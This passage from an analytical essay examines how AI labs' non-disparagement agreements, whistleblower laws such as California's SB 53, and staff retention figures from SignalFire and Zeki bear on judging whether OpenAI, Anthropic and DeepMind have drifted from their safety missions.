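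For everyone else, the wording of the release varied. Some people received an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who later headed research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received one that released her only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. She pointed out that the original contract could only be changed in writing signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was unclear. OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had sued someone after sending one, and that probably protected people more than the wording did.

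### Five in five hundred

Within about a week of OpenAI's memo, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to measure how many people were still silenced. It listed more than 500 former staff who might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported their release.

The title refers to warrant canaries, which are statements on some companies' websites that the government has never secretly ordered them to hand over customer data. A company deletes the statement if such an order comes. The LessWrong version asked former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company to say so publicly. As more of them did so, the others' silence would become more noticeable.

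The writers worried most about people who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI companies. These included Paul Christiano, by then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. If such a person had secretly promised never to criticise OpenAI, the public couldn't have much confidence in their judgment of its models.

Five out of 500 does not mean that 99% of former staff were still under the agreement, because 500 was an upper limit and several people on or near the list had never signed. They included Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe, Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Irving, who had left before any of his equity vested.

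The count of five includes only people who announced their release, so OpenAI may have released more. One former employee from 2017 said that the release email let them criticise OpenAI, but they were still bound by a promise not to reveal that the agreement had existed, so they couldn't say they were free of it. They asked the human resources department for permission to mention it and got it, but someone less persistent might have kept quiet.

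A week later, almost none of the former employees had said they were free of the clause, but Piper was confident that nearly all of them had been released from it. About half a dozen whom she had interviewed before the memo later told her that OpenAI had released them, and she saw no reason the company would have singled them out. People who had signed before 2019 didn't always get an email, but those she knew of who asked for a release got one. Nobody had contacted her to say they'd been left out. One of the post's writers was still uneasy, since people who remained under the agreement couldn't safely say so. Piper is probably right, because breaking a public promise to hundreds of people would have been hard to hide and wouldn't have gained OpenAI much.

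Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under the agreement until that May, objected to the post's interpretation of the terms. The writers had taken the clause about interfering with OpenAI's relationships to forbid any action that might damage OpenAI's finances, which would cover a lot of regulation. Hilton thought the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing those relationships, for instance by luring away a supplier. The writers added a note about his objection on June 1, saying that they weren't lawyers and weren't confident he was wrong.

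Hilton also doubted that the agreement had much effect on people in policy jobs, who already avoid attacking companies in public so as not to seem partisan. He suspected that some had never noticed the clause. Others replied that a secret obligation to a company is a conflict of interest for anyone who judges its products, even if it never changes a decision. They added that OpenAI's control over who could sell equity was frightening whatever the clause meant.

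Hilton's narrower reading seems to fit the wording better. But a former employee deciding whether to publish a harsh evaluation of an OpenAI model would have had to risk a lot of money on that reading, and also worry about a separate non-disparagement clause. In any case, his critics complained that outsiders couldn't find out whether the agreement had changed anyone's conduct, so they didn't need to show that it had.

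### What kept people quiet besides the contract

Barnes had signed the agreement, and she said that fear of losing money over it had never influenced her decisions. She had assumed that it couldn't possibly cover reasonable, factual criticism. Having signed probably had some effect, she thought, mostly because she wanted to be known as someone who keeps her agreements. She considered three other restraints more important:

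- Confidentiality agreements forbid people to reveal what they saw inside a company. A non-disparagement clause only adds something when the criticism uses public information.
- Labs have informal power. They can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly, or make life difficult for the critic's friends who still work there.
- Many researchers want people to see them as neutral experts, and they worry that public criticism would make them look like campaigners.

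Barnes's case may not be typical. METR's work depends partly on cooperation from the labs, so the second and third restraints probably affect her more than someone who leaves the industry. But confidentiality applies to nearly everyone. In the open letter that Kokotajlo helped organise in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

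Journalists noticed how little the signatories revealed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported only one specific charge from Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the signatories' other agreements might explain why the charges lacked detail. The New Yorker's later report on the GPT-4 release in India supports Kokotajlo's charge, so dismissing the letter in 2024 for lack of detail was too hasty.

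Mrinank Sharma also said he kept his internal documents private because of confidentiality. OpenAI's release therefore removed a restraint that was fairly minor, at least for Barnes. A released employee can write that the company is reckless but usually can't reveal which test it skipped, so exit statements tend towards general warnings.

Barnes liked an idea of Christiano's that might avoid some of these problems. Labs would mark certain public commitments as "underlined", and employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions to them. She thought it would suit promises to stop development at a given level of danger. Employees wouldn't have to leave to object, and readers would see each objection next to the claim it concerned.

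### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement agreements, though on less drastic terms. In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he knew from private information that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but that it had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June 1. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

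In his reply, McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but that description didn't hold up well. A researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 answered that their agreement had been very explicit that they could not mention it. McCandlish then wrote that he wasn't denying that Anthropic had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements. The company later released the researcher from the whole agreement, which went further than the exception for safety.

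The number of people who signed isn't public. Another researcher, who left in June 2023, said that Anthropic hadn't offered them any such deal, and companies usually offer severance agreements to people they dismiss or lay off. A start-up founder who joined the discussion had received template severance letters from an investor and a law firm, and both contained the same kinds of clause. That makes it more plausible that Anthropic copied standard terms without much thought.

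Anthropic put much less pressure on employees than OpenAI did, because those who refused to sign lost extra pay but kept what they had earned. The difference matters less to outsiders. If a company paid someone any amount to stay silent and keep the agreement secret, outsiders can't take that silence as a sign of satisfaction. Anthropic also didn't explain itself until Habryka pressed it to, more than a month after OpenAI's terms became public.

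Google DeepMind's exit terms have had far less scrutiny. Irving, who worked there after OpenAI, said that his only such obligation to its parent company was a "more normal", time-limited promise not to recruit its staff, but one person's contract is weak evidence of what others signed.

### The law and company policies in late 2026

Whistleblower laws did little for AI researchers in 2024 because, as Sayidali and colleagues note, they mostly protected people who reported illegal conduct. It wasn't illegal to build a dangerous model or underfund a safety team.

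The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, partly changed this. Developers of the most powerful models may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, or retaliate against those who do. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* analyses these protections. Any employee can now report to the authorities that their company has broken the act, for example by making materially false statements about its safety measures or not following its own published framework. A complaint that a large lab skipped a test its framework required would probably qualify.

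Reports about dangers that break no law get narrower protection. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and it isn't clear whether that means just a few members of a safety team or extends to everyone who works on information security. Contractors aren't covered, although labs often hire them to test models. The danger must also involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

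The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, a negligible sum for a large lab, though the employee can also sue for damages. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. LawAI views the act more favourably overall but considers its whistleblower provisions only a partial success.

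Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and give directors quarterly summaries. Anthropic already had an anonymous line in 2024 for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Reports went by default to McCandlish, and employees who didn't trust him could go to the board, where their contact was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. An employee acknowledged that complaining to her about her brother might be uncomfortable and said he would suggest adding another director.

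SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the power to act, but it doesn't protect someone who posts on X. If these channels work, some complaints that would once have become exit statements will go to officials instead, and the public may never hear about them. Someone who leaves quietly in 2026 may therefore have already reported a concern.

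Congress has done less. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley and five other senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would prohibit retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley argues that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs discourage disclosures. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill. It went to committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action by June 2026.

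A bipartisan House draft published that month could weaken existing protection. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the affected laws as those "targeting the development of AI models". It isn't clear whether that would include SB 53's whistleblower rules, which are part of California's labour code. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals it was considering.

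OpenAI dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers in May 2024 and seems to have made no detailed public statement about its exit terms since. Anthropic promised to remove its own non-disparagement terms at about the same time. Both companies kept confidentiality agreements, and mutual non-disparagement agreements remain in force at both.

### What happens when the law loosens NDAs

We can't observe what would have happened at OpenAI without the exit agreement. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) provides the best causal evidence on what such contracts suppress, using data from ordinary American workplaces. The paper's definition of "NDA" includes non-disparagement terms.

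The problem they had to solve is that industries with more NDAs also get better ratings from their workers. NDAs might be hiding complaints, or good employers might just be more likely to use them. So the economists looked at three states that suddenly limited what NDAs could do. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using them to conceal various kinds of unlawful conduct at work. (California's law covered any unlawful act in the workplace and reached contracts that people had already signed, while New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment.)

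The 2022 draft *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* uses nearly 3.9 million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously rate their employers, and a survey of 33,000 workers that shows how common NDAs are in each industry. NDAs cover 41% of workers in construction, for example, and 70% in professional and technical services.

The economists compared reviews before and after each law. The same states had also passed other rules against harassment, which might have made workplaces better, so the economists checked whether ratings changed more in industries where NDAs were common than in those where they were rarer. They then subtracted the same difference in states that hadn't changed their laws, in case industries where NDAs were common were getting worse everywhere. Economists call this a triple-difference design.

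In the draft's main estimate, ratings drop by 0.27 stars more in an industry where everyone has signed an NDA than in one where no one has. About 60% of workers in a typical industry had an NDA, so the typical effect is a drop of 0.16 stars (0.6 × 0.27), or about 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48 stars.

The published figure is slightly larger, about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose 24%. The "Cons" section of reviews got about 8% longer, while "Pros" stayed the same length on average. Ratings fell mostly at employers that already had low ones, so the gap between good and bad employers widened.

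This last result is the most interesting for AI labs. The worst employers seem to have had the most to hide, and broad NDAs made them look more like the others. If contracts hid the same share of complaints everywhere, an observer could still compare companies by how much criticism became public. If the same pattern holds at AI labs, equally quiet departures at two companies don't show that the two are equally well run.

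Sockin and colleagues attribute the extra criticism to more reporting and think it unlikely that workplaces suddenly got worse. This fits well with their finding that reviewers became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, as one would expect if they feared retaliation less. In *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs. Criticism can therefore increase while conduct improves, perhaps because employers who can no longer hide a problem have more reason to fix it.

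News coverage of NDAs also peaked around the time the laws passed, and the 2022 draft attributes 20% to 30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to that publicity. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Hostead, Huang and Pinto, 2025), which studies the same three laws, raises the possibility that journalists also tried harder to get information from employees. Something like this surely happened at OpenAI, where Piper's reports and the release came within a week and reporters began calling former staff.

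Limits on NDAs can also affect hiring. In *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, Chen, Ma and Zhang studied more than 50,000 start-ups and found that laws weakening NDAs in harassment cases reduced the hiring of women by about 8%, mostly among junior women. An AI lab that can't silence its critics might similarly become more reluctant to hire people who seem likely to object, which would reduce later criticism even without a contract.

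### Why the numbers may not carry over to AI researchers

An average over millions of anonymous reviews is a poor guide to what a few dozen well-known people would have said. Glassdoor reviewers risk relatively little because they are anonymous, although companies have filed over 100 lawsuits to identify them. A safety researcher who criticises OpenAI does so under their own name, in a small field where people know each other, and in 2023 could have lost millions of dollars. This suggests that OpenAI's exit agreement suppressed a larger share of criticism than ordinary NDAs do.

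There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Famous researchers can easily find work and afford lawyers, and they know that suing them would be a public relations disaster for the company. Barnes and perhaps others barely thought about the clause. OpenAI's staff were already covered by California's 2019 law, which let them reveal unlawful acts at work. Their typical complaints, such as that the company had put products ahead of safety, don't allege anything unlawful, so a study of laws about unlawful conduct can't show how many such complaints the contract prevented.

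The direction of the effect probably carries over better than its size, so it would be a mistake to apply the 6% to OpenAI.

### Reading silence before and after May 2024

When someone left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024 with vested equity and said nothing, an observer should learn almost nothing from it, for the reason given in the earlier calculation of what silence is worth. The silence of people who never signed, like Irving, is a little more informative. So is silence from employees who left after the release, because speaking no longer puts their vested equity at risk in the same way. It is still weak reassurance. They may be under confidentiality agreements, and as long as OpenAI is private, they depend on it for the chance to sell their shares. (OpenAI told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked.)

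Speech is harder to interpret, because releasing former staff from their agreements can produce a burst of criticism even if the company hasn't changed. Suppose that 10 of the people who leave a lab each year would like to criticise it, and that contracts silence nine of them. Outsiders hear one critic a year. After four years, 36 people have unspoken complaints. If the company then releases everyone, and a quarter of those 36 speak up along with all 10 of that year's new critics, outsiders hear 19 critics. The next year the number might drop to about 10, so the lab would seem to get worse and then improve without having changed.

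Something like this backlog appeared in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees, including Hilton, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Hilton could hardly have signed it under the old terms. The brief is evidence about OpenAI's conduct over many years, but its date mostly reflects the lawsuit and the release from those terms, so it shouldn't count as a sign that things got worse in 2025.

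The date of the event a critic describes is more useful as evidence of drift than the date of the criticism. If complaints published after a lab releases former staff from their agreements are mostly about old decisions, the release is enough to explain them. Drift becomes a better explanation if the complaints are increasingly about new decisions and criticism stays high after the backlog of old complaints has cleared. Comparing the lab with one whose contracts didn't change would also help, but Anthropic is a poor comparison because it began loosening its own terms only nine days after OpenAI.

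Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler all left OpenAI in the autumn of 2024 and never faced the old terms. Their statements might have stayed private if they had left a year earlier, so the jump in public criticism in 2024 is partly a result of the new rules. Those rules don't explain the criticism from Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, or from Leike, who posted his thread six days before OpenAI released former staff from the old terms, when its papers still threatened the equity of people who criticised it.

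## Retention rates built from professional-network profiles

Departures are hard to hide, even though an exit agreement can stop people from explaining why they left, because most of them eventually add a new job to their LinkedIn profile. Data firms collect millions of these profiles and use them to estimate how long companies keep their staff.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people, published the best-known figures in May 2025. It found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

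SignalFire's retention figures may reflect much besides how staff view each company's mission. SignalFire mostly credited Anthropic's high retention to its culture, its flexible work and the popularity of its Claude models with engineers. It also expected some of the movement of staff, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports the figures alongside a podcast remark from that summer in which Dario Amodei came close to treating retention as a measure of support for the mission. He said that Meta's enormous pay offers were an attempt to buy "alignment with the mission", which he said nobody can buy. Falling retention would be good evidence of drift if he were right.

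None of the four rates is bad by ordinary standards. If the same share of people leaves each year, Anthropic's two-year rate of 80% means that it loses about 11% of its staff annually, compared with 12% at DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. LinkedIn studied 32 million profiles and found that a typical person had a 59% chance of staying two years, according to CleanLink's *Factors Linked To Good Employee Retention*. That figure is a low standard because it covers every kind of job, so engineers at established technology companies are a fairer comparison. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that just over 52% of them stay four years, which means about 15% leave annually. By that measure, OpenAI retains staff slightly worse than normal and Anthropic somewhat better.

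The flow ratios are harder to interpret, because a larger company has more people who could leave. Suppose OpenAI had 1,600 engineers and Anthropic 400, and 2% of each group moved to the other company in a year. Then 32 people would go to Anthropic and 8 to OpenAI, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though engineers at both companies were equally likely to move. SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted for size. It also gives no counts, so 8 to 1 could mean 80 people against 10, or 8 against 1.

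### From a profile to a percentage

To calculate a retention rate, a data firm has to collect profiles, match them to employers, classify the job titles, date the exits, and choose whom to count. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

People with no public profile are missing from the counts of both hires and leavers. This has little effect on the retention rate unless they leave at an unusual rate. People who have a profile but omit a job that went badly distort the figure more. Suppose a lab hires 100 people and 20 leave within two years, so the true retention rate is 80%. If five of the 20 never list the job, the database contains 95 hires, 80 of whom stayed, and the measured rate is 84%, an error twice as large as the gap between Anthropic's and DeepMind's rates.

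Matching profiles to employers is hard. SignalFire couldn't separate Meta's AI researchers from its other staff, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta AI as a distinct organisation. Its 64% retention rate for Meta therefore covers the whole company, most of whose staff don't build AI models. Transfers within Alphabet, Google's parent, may also look like departures, such as when a DeepMind researcher moves to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

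Job titles are harder to classify at AI labs than elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their technical employees "member of technical staff", whether they train models, test them for dangerous abilities or maintain the computers. SignalFire's August 2025 study left "ambiguous" titles out of its count of engineers, while other firms include "member of technical staff" in theirs. Two databases can therefore count quite different people as engineers at the same lab.

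Exit dates on profiles tend to be late. When Jackson wrote about Anthropic's retention, two of its engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, had reportedly gone to Meta, but neither had updated his public profiles. Noncompete clauses can cause a longer delay at DeepMind, which reportedly holds some researchers to terms of six to 12 months, during which they draw their normal salary and do no work, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. These researchers could honestly list DeepMind as their employer for up to a year after stopping work there.

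When people are slow to update their profiles after leaving, a company's retention looks better than it is, particularly in the most recent months. If a lab hired 400 people in a year and lost 100, it made four hires for each departure. But if half of those who left haven't updated their profiles, the ratio appears to be eight to one. The delay is probably longest for people who quit without another job lined up, including some who resign in protest, because they have no new job to announce.

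Profiles also rarely distinguish a resignation from a dismissal. Meta announced about 10,000 job cuts in March 2023, within the period that SignalFire studied, so Meta's 64% retention rate partly reflects layoffs. Similarly, a safety researcher whose profile shows a departure from a lab may have resigned in objection to mission drift or been dismissed for poor performance.

### Who the 80% are

Journalists widely repeated SignalFire's 80% figure but disagreed about which employees it covered. SignalFire says it followed employees "hired at least 2 years ago" to the end of their second year. Nolan described them as employees hired "over the last two years", which is nearly the opposite. Jackson described them as people hired between 2021 and early 2023, which is consistent with SignalFire's wording but adds dates.

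At a company that is growing quickly, the retention rate can depend heavily on which hires are counted. Suppose a lab hires 100 people in one January and 300 the next, and 10% of each group leaves every year. At the end of the second year, 81 of the first 100 remain, so two-year retention is 81%. Of the 300 newer hires, 270 remain. Counting everybody hired over the two years gives 351 out of 400, or 88%. The second figure is higher only because most of the people in it have had one year in which to leave instead of two.

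SignalFire's definition avoids that problem, but it leaves few people to count at Anthropic. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. If about 100 people at Anthropic qualified, its two-point lead over DeepMind amounts to two people. Chance alone could move a rate based on 100 people by four points or more in either direction. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too big to dismiss as chance.

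The data are also old. People hired by early 2023 finished their second year by early 2025, about a year before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so they can't have stayed those two years because they approved of the company's conduct in 2026. Yet in June 2026, The Pixel Pioneers' *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026), a repost of an industry newsletter, still compared Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI by the same rates.

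SignalFire published a new edition that month, but it doesn't update the comparison. SignalFire (2026) pooled six AI labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere) and reported how their staff divide by function. Human resources and recruiting account for 9.2% of staff, finance for 5.1% and legal work for 2.3%, all higher than at the big technology companies. The shares in sales, marketing and design are similar to those at the big companies, which SignalFire attributes to the labs' change from research outfits into commercial businesses.

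SignalFire's breakdown of staff by type of work is in some ways closer to a measure of mission drift than retention is, because drift is partly a shift of staff from one kind of work to another. If SignalFire published the breakdown for each lab every year, with a category for safety, an observer could see whether safety's share was shrinking. But this edition of its report has no safety category, and it pools six very different labs, so a figure could change because one of them hired a sales force.

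### A headcount from a petition

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly everyone at the company signed an open letter supporting him. For *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024), Sherwood News took the 702 names on the latest version of the letter it could find and asked Live Data Technologies, a firm that tracks job changes, how many had since left. By September 2024, about ten months later, 41 had, or 6%.

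This is much lower than expected from SignalFire's retention rate. If OpenAI lost a third of its hires over two years at a steady pace, about 15% would have left in ten months, or more than 100 of the 702. Outdated profiles probably explain some of the difference, as Sherwood News acknowledges. The two studies also followed different people. Many of the signatories had joined in 2023 and would have lost all their equity if they had left before their first anniversary.

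OpenAI also had roughly 770 employees at the time, and nearly 70 of them didn't sign, including many of the best-known people who left in 2024. Employees who declined to back Altman were presumably more likely to leave, but that alone can't explain the gap. Even if all the non-signers had left by September, OpenAI would have lost about 109 people, or 14%.

The 6% is still a useful check on impressions. Most staff weren't leaving, though readers in September 2024 could easily have thought they were after Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and the research vice-president Barret Zoph resigned within hours of each other, following a summer of safety departures. This is consistent with a small group reacting to something that affected only its own work, but also with most employees not sharing that group's view of the mission.

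### Zeki's newer figures

The most recent comparison of the labs comes from Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about technical talent. In August 2026, Zeki used public information to analyze 20,900 people at ten companies, and *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the analysis.

Zeki counts scientists and engineers who do research or build machine-learning systems, along with anyone whose title is "member of technical staff". It leaves out managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff and non-technical staff, so it may not count heads of safety teams or policy researchers. Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and Mrinank Sharma might all have been missing from a dataset like this one.

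Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

SignalFire had published a similar measure in August 2025, covering engineers over the previous year. Its ratios were 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google as a whole, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. SignalFire and Zeki rank the companies in the same order, but Zeki's figure for Anthropic is eight times SignalFire's. The periods overlap by about half, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Job titles may explain some of it, since Zeki includes members of technical staff and SignalFire may have excluded many of them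 as ambiguous.

The two firms' figures should not be combined into one trend, since even a single firm's figures can change for technical reasons. *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026), the consultancy BCG's quarterly count of skilled people moving between countries, reports restated figures and warns that a new method has made them not directly comparable with earlier editions. Neither Zeki nor SignalFire has published an error rate, though in a press release Zeki Data (2025) called its data on technical staff the most accurate "ever created".

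### How growth inflates the ratio

The ratio of hires to departures depends on hiring as much as on leaving, so a ratio of 22 is not necessarily a sign of overwhelming loyalty. For example, two labs that each start the year with 1,000 people and lose 100 of them have both lost 10% of their opening headcount. If one hires 1,600 people and the other hires 300, the first has a ratio of 16 and the second a ratio of 3.

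An observer who knows how fast a company grew can recover the exits. Let *g* be growth over the year as a fraction of opening headcount, and let *r* be the arrivals-to-departures ratio. Growth equals arrivals minus departures, and arrivals are *r* times departures, so growth is (*r* − 1) times departures. Therefore:

**departures as a share of opening headcount = g / (r − 1)**

Zeki reports that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% a year at OpenAI. The formula therefore gives exit rates of about 7% for Anthropic (1.52 / 21) and 21% for OpenAI (0.97 / 4.7). A nearly fourfold difference in the ratios thus corresponds to about a threefold difference in exit rates.

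Opening headcount isn't an ideal denominator for companies like these, since many of the people who left during the year had also joined during it. Dividing by the average of the opening and closing headcounts gives departure rates of about 4% for Anthropic and 14% for OpenAI. Both calculations count the same departures, but the second makes the companies' retention look better.

| Company | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Hires per exit, year to mid-2025 (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure, 2025 (Zeki) | Average yearly growth (Zeki) | Implied yearly exits, share of opening headcount |
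|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 | 152% | About 7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 | 97% | About 21% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 | 3 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | Not reported; about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% | Unknown |

The implied exits are rough estimates because the growth rates are averages since 2022, the ratios are for 2025 alone, and growth at these companies varies widely from year to year. Anthropic's total staff grew by about 250% in 2023, according to Pasricha's figures. The implied exits drop to about 5% if its technical staff grew by only 100% in 2025, and are 12% if its technical staff grew by 250%.

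OpenAI's growth can be roughly checked against its total headcount, which rose from about 1,700 in September 2024, according to Sherwood News, to more than 4,000 by March 2026, according to TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider analysis. That is growth of around 77% a year, although it covers all staff, not just technical staff. Putting 77% into the formula lowers the implied exits from 21% to 16%. OpenAI's rate would match Anthropic's 7% only if its technical staff had grown by about a third in 2025, which seems unlikely. If Zeki's ratios are about right, OpenAI probably did lose a larger share of its technical staff than Anthropic.

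By the same formula, SignalFire's ratio of 2.68 at 152% growth would mean that Anthropic's departures in one year equaled 90% of its opening headcount. This is very hard to reconcile with SignalFire's finding that 80% of Anthropic's hires stay for two years. The ratio probably covers a subset of engineers that grew much more slowly than the company, or it missed many new hires. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) named Meta the best performer, passing over Anthropic and OpenAI because their small headcounts and short histories made their retention difficult to assess.

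### Short tenure without many exits

Fast growth also lowers another common statistic, median tenure, and the low figure can be mistaken for a sign of high turnover. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that its median employee had been there for about nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). A company that grows by 152% a year doubles in size every nine months, so half its staff would have joined in the last nine months even if nobody had ever left.

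Fast hiring can also explain most of the short average tenure at OpenAI, which TalentProfile puts at 16 months. If headcount grew steadily by 97% a year and nobody left, the average would still be only about 18 months.

So tenure shows very little about whether people are leaving, but it may matter for drift in another way. Kedrosky argued that a large number of recent hires could put pressure on a company that presents itself as mission-driven. Measures based on departures can't detect drift caused by hiring. Suppose a lab has 100 employees who joined for its safety mission, and all of them stay while it hires 900 people who mainly want to build products. Retention among the original staff is 100%, and the ratio of arrivals to departures is infinite. But the original staff are now a tenth of the company, and they will probably lose most arguments in which numbers count.

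### DeepMind's fall from 12 to 2

DeepMind's ratio may have fallen because more people are leaving, though other explanations are possible. An increase in departures is plausible because Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to launch a start-up with several colleagues, and rivals had hired several senior researchers that summer.

A hiring slowdown would also lower the ratio of hires to departures. If 5% of DeepMind's technical staff leave every year and it hires 60% of its opening headcount, the ratio is 12. If it later hires only 10%, the ratio falls to 2, even though each person is as likely to leave as before. Zeki's growth rate of 27% can't show whether departures rose or hiring slowed, because it is an average over good and bad years. If DeepMind were still growing at 27% with a ratio of 2, its yearly departures would also be 27% of opening headcount,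 which would be startling. If growth had slowed to 8%, departures would be 8%.

The starting point may also be too high. Google announced the merger of DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, the same quarter in which Zeki recorded a ratio of about 12. A Brain researcher who changed "Google" to "Google DeepMind" on LinkedIn that spring could look like a new hire without having changed jobs. Zeki may have corrected for this, but Nolan doesn't mention it when describing the method.

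Nolan also reports that DeepMind had a "net loss" of specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, on the basis that they made up 19.2% of departures over 12 months but only 15.6% of arrivals. These are shares of groups of different sizes. With two arrivals for each departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 such specialists and 200 joiners about 31. DeepMind would have gained about 12 specialists, even as their share of the staff fell.

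Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. If researchers were leaving mainly because DeepMind had become too commercial or careless, it would be odd for a fifth of them to choose Meta. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, notes that the fall in retention coincided with tighter rules on publishing research, but the profile data don't record why people left.

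### Whether profile data measure anything real

These methods are hard to test against companies' own personnel records because firms don't disclose turnover, as Li, Lourie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Employee turnover and firm performance*. They tested the data indirectly, by building turnover rates from online profiles for a large number of firms and checking whether those rates predicted the firms' later performance.

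Firms with higher turnover had a lower return on assets and slower sales growth one quarter later. The link was stronger at small and young firms, in places where workers were scarce, and at firms trying to replace the people they had lost. Turnover was also associated with later stock returns, which suggests that investors hadn't fully taken it into account. Klement, in *Employee turnover is costly*, describes what appears to be the same research as covering 3,612 American companies.

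Profile-based turnover wouldn't predict anything if it were mostly noise, so its predictive power is decent evidence that the method works on average. But errors may cancel out over thousands of companies and still distort the rate at one. A few late profile updates per company matter little in an analysis of 3,612 firms, but in a group of 100 early Anthropic hires, five late updates would change the retention rate by five percentage points.

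The link between turnover and firm performance disappeared at firms with very low turnover, and Li and colleagues conclude that some turnover can be beneficial. Revelio Labs, which supplied the profile data, goes further in *Employee Turnover And Firm Performance*, describing extremely low turnover as a possible bad sign for later performance. Anthropic's low exit rate therefore isn't necessarily good news, even for its shareholders.

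The larger difficulty is that this research is about financial performance. Mission drift usually means a shift towards commercial aims, and a company that made the shift successfully would probably see its sales rise. A measure could therefore predict disappointing sales accurately and still give no warning that a lab was neglecting safety. No study of this kind has tested whether profile-based turnover predicts a broken safety commitment.

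### No category for safety and no reason for leaving

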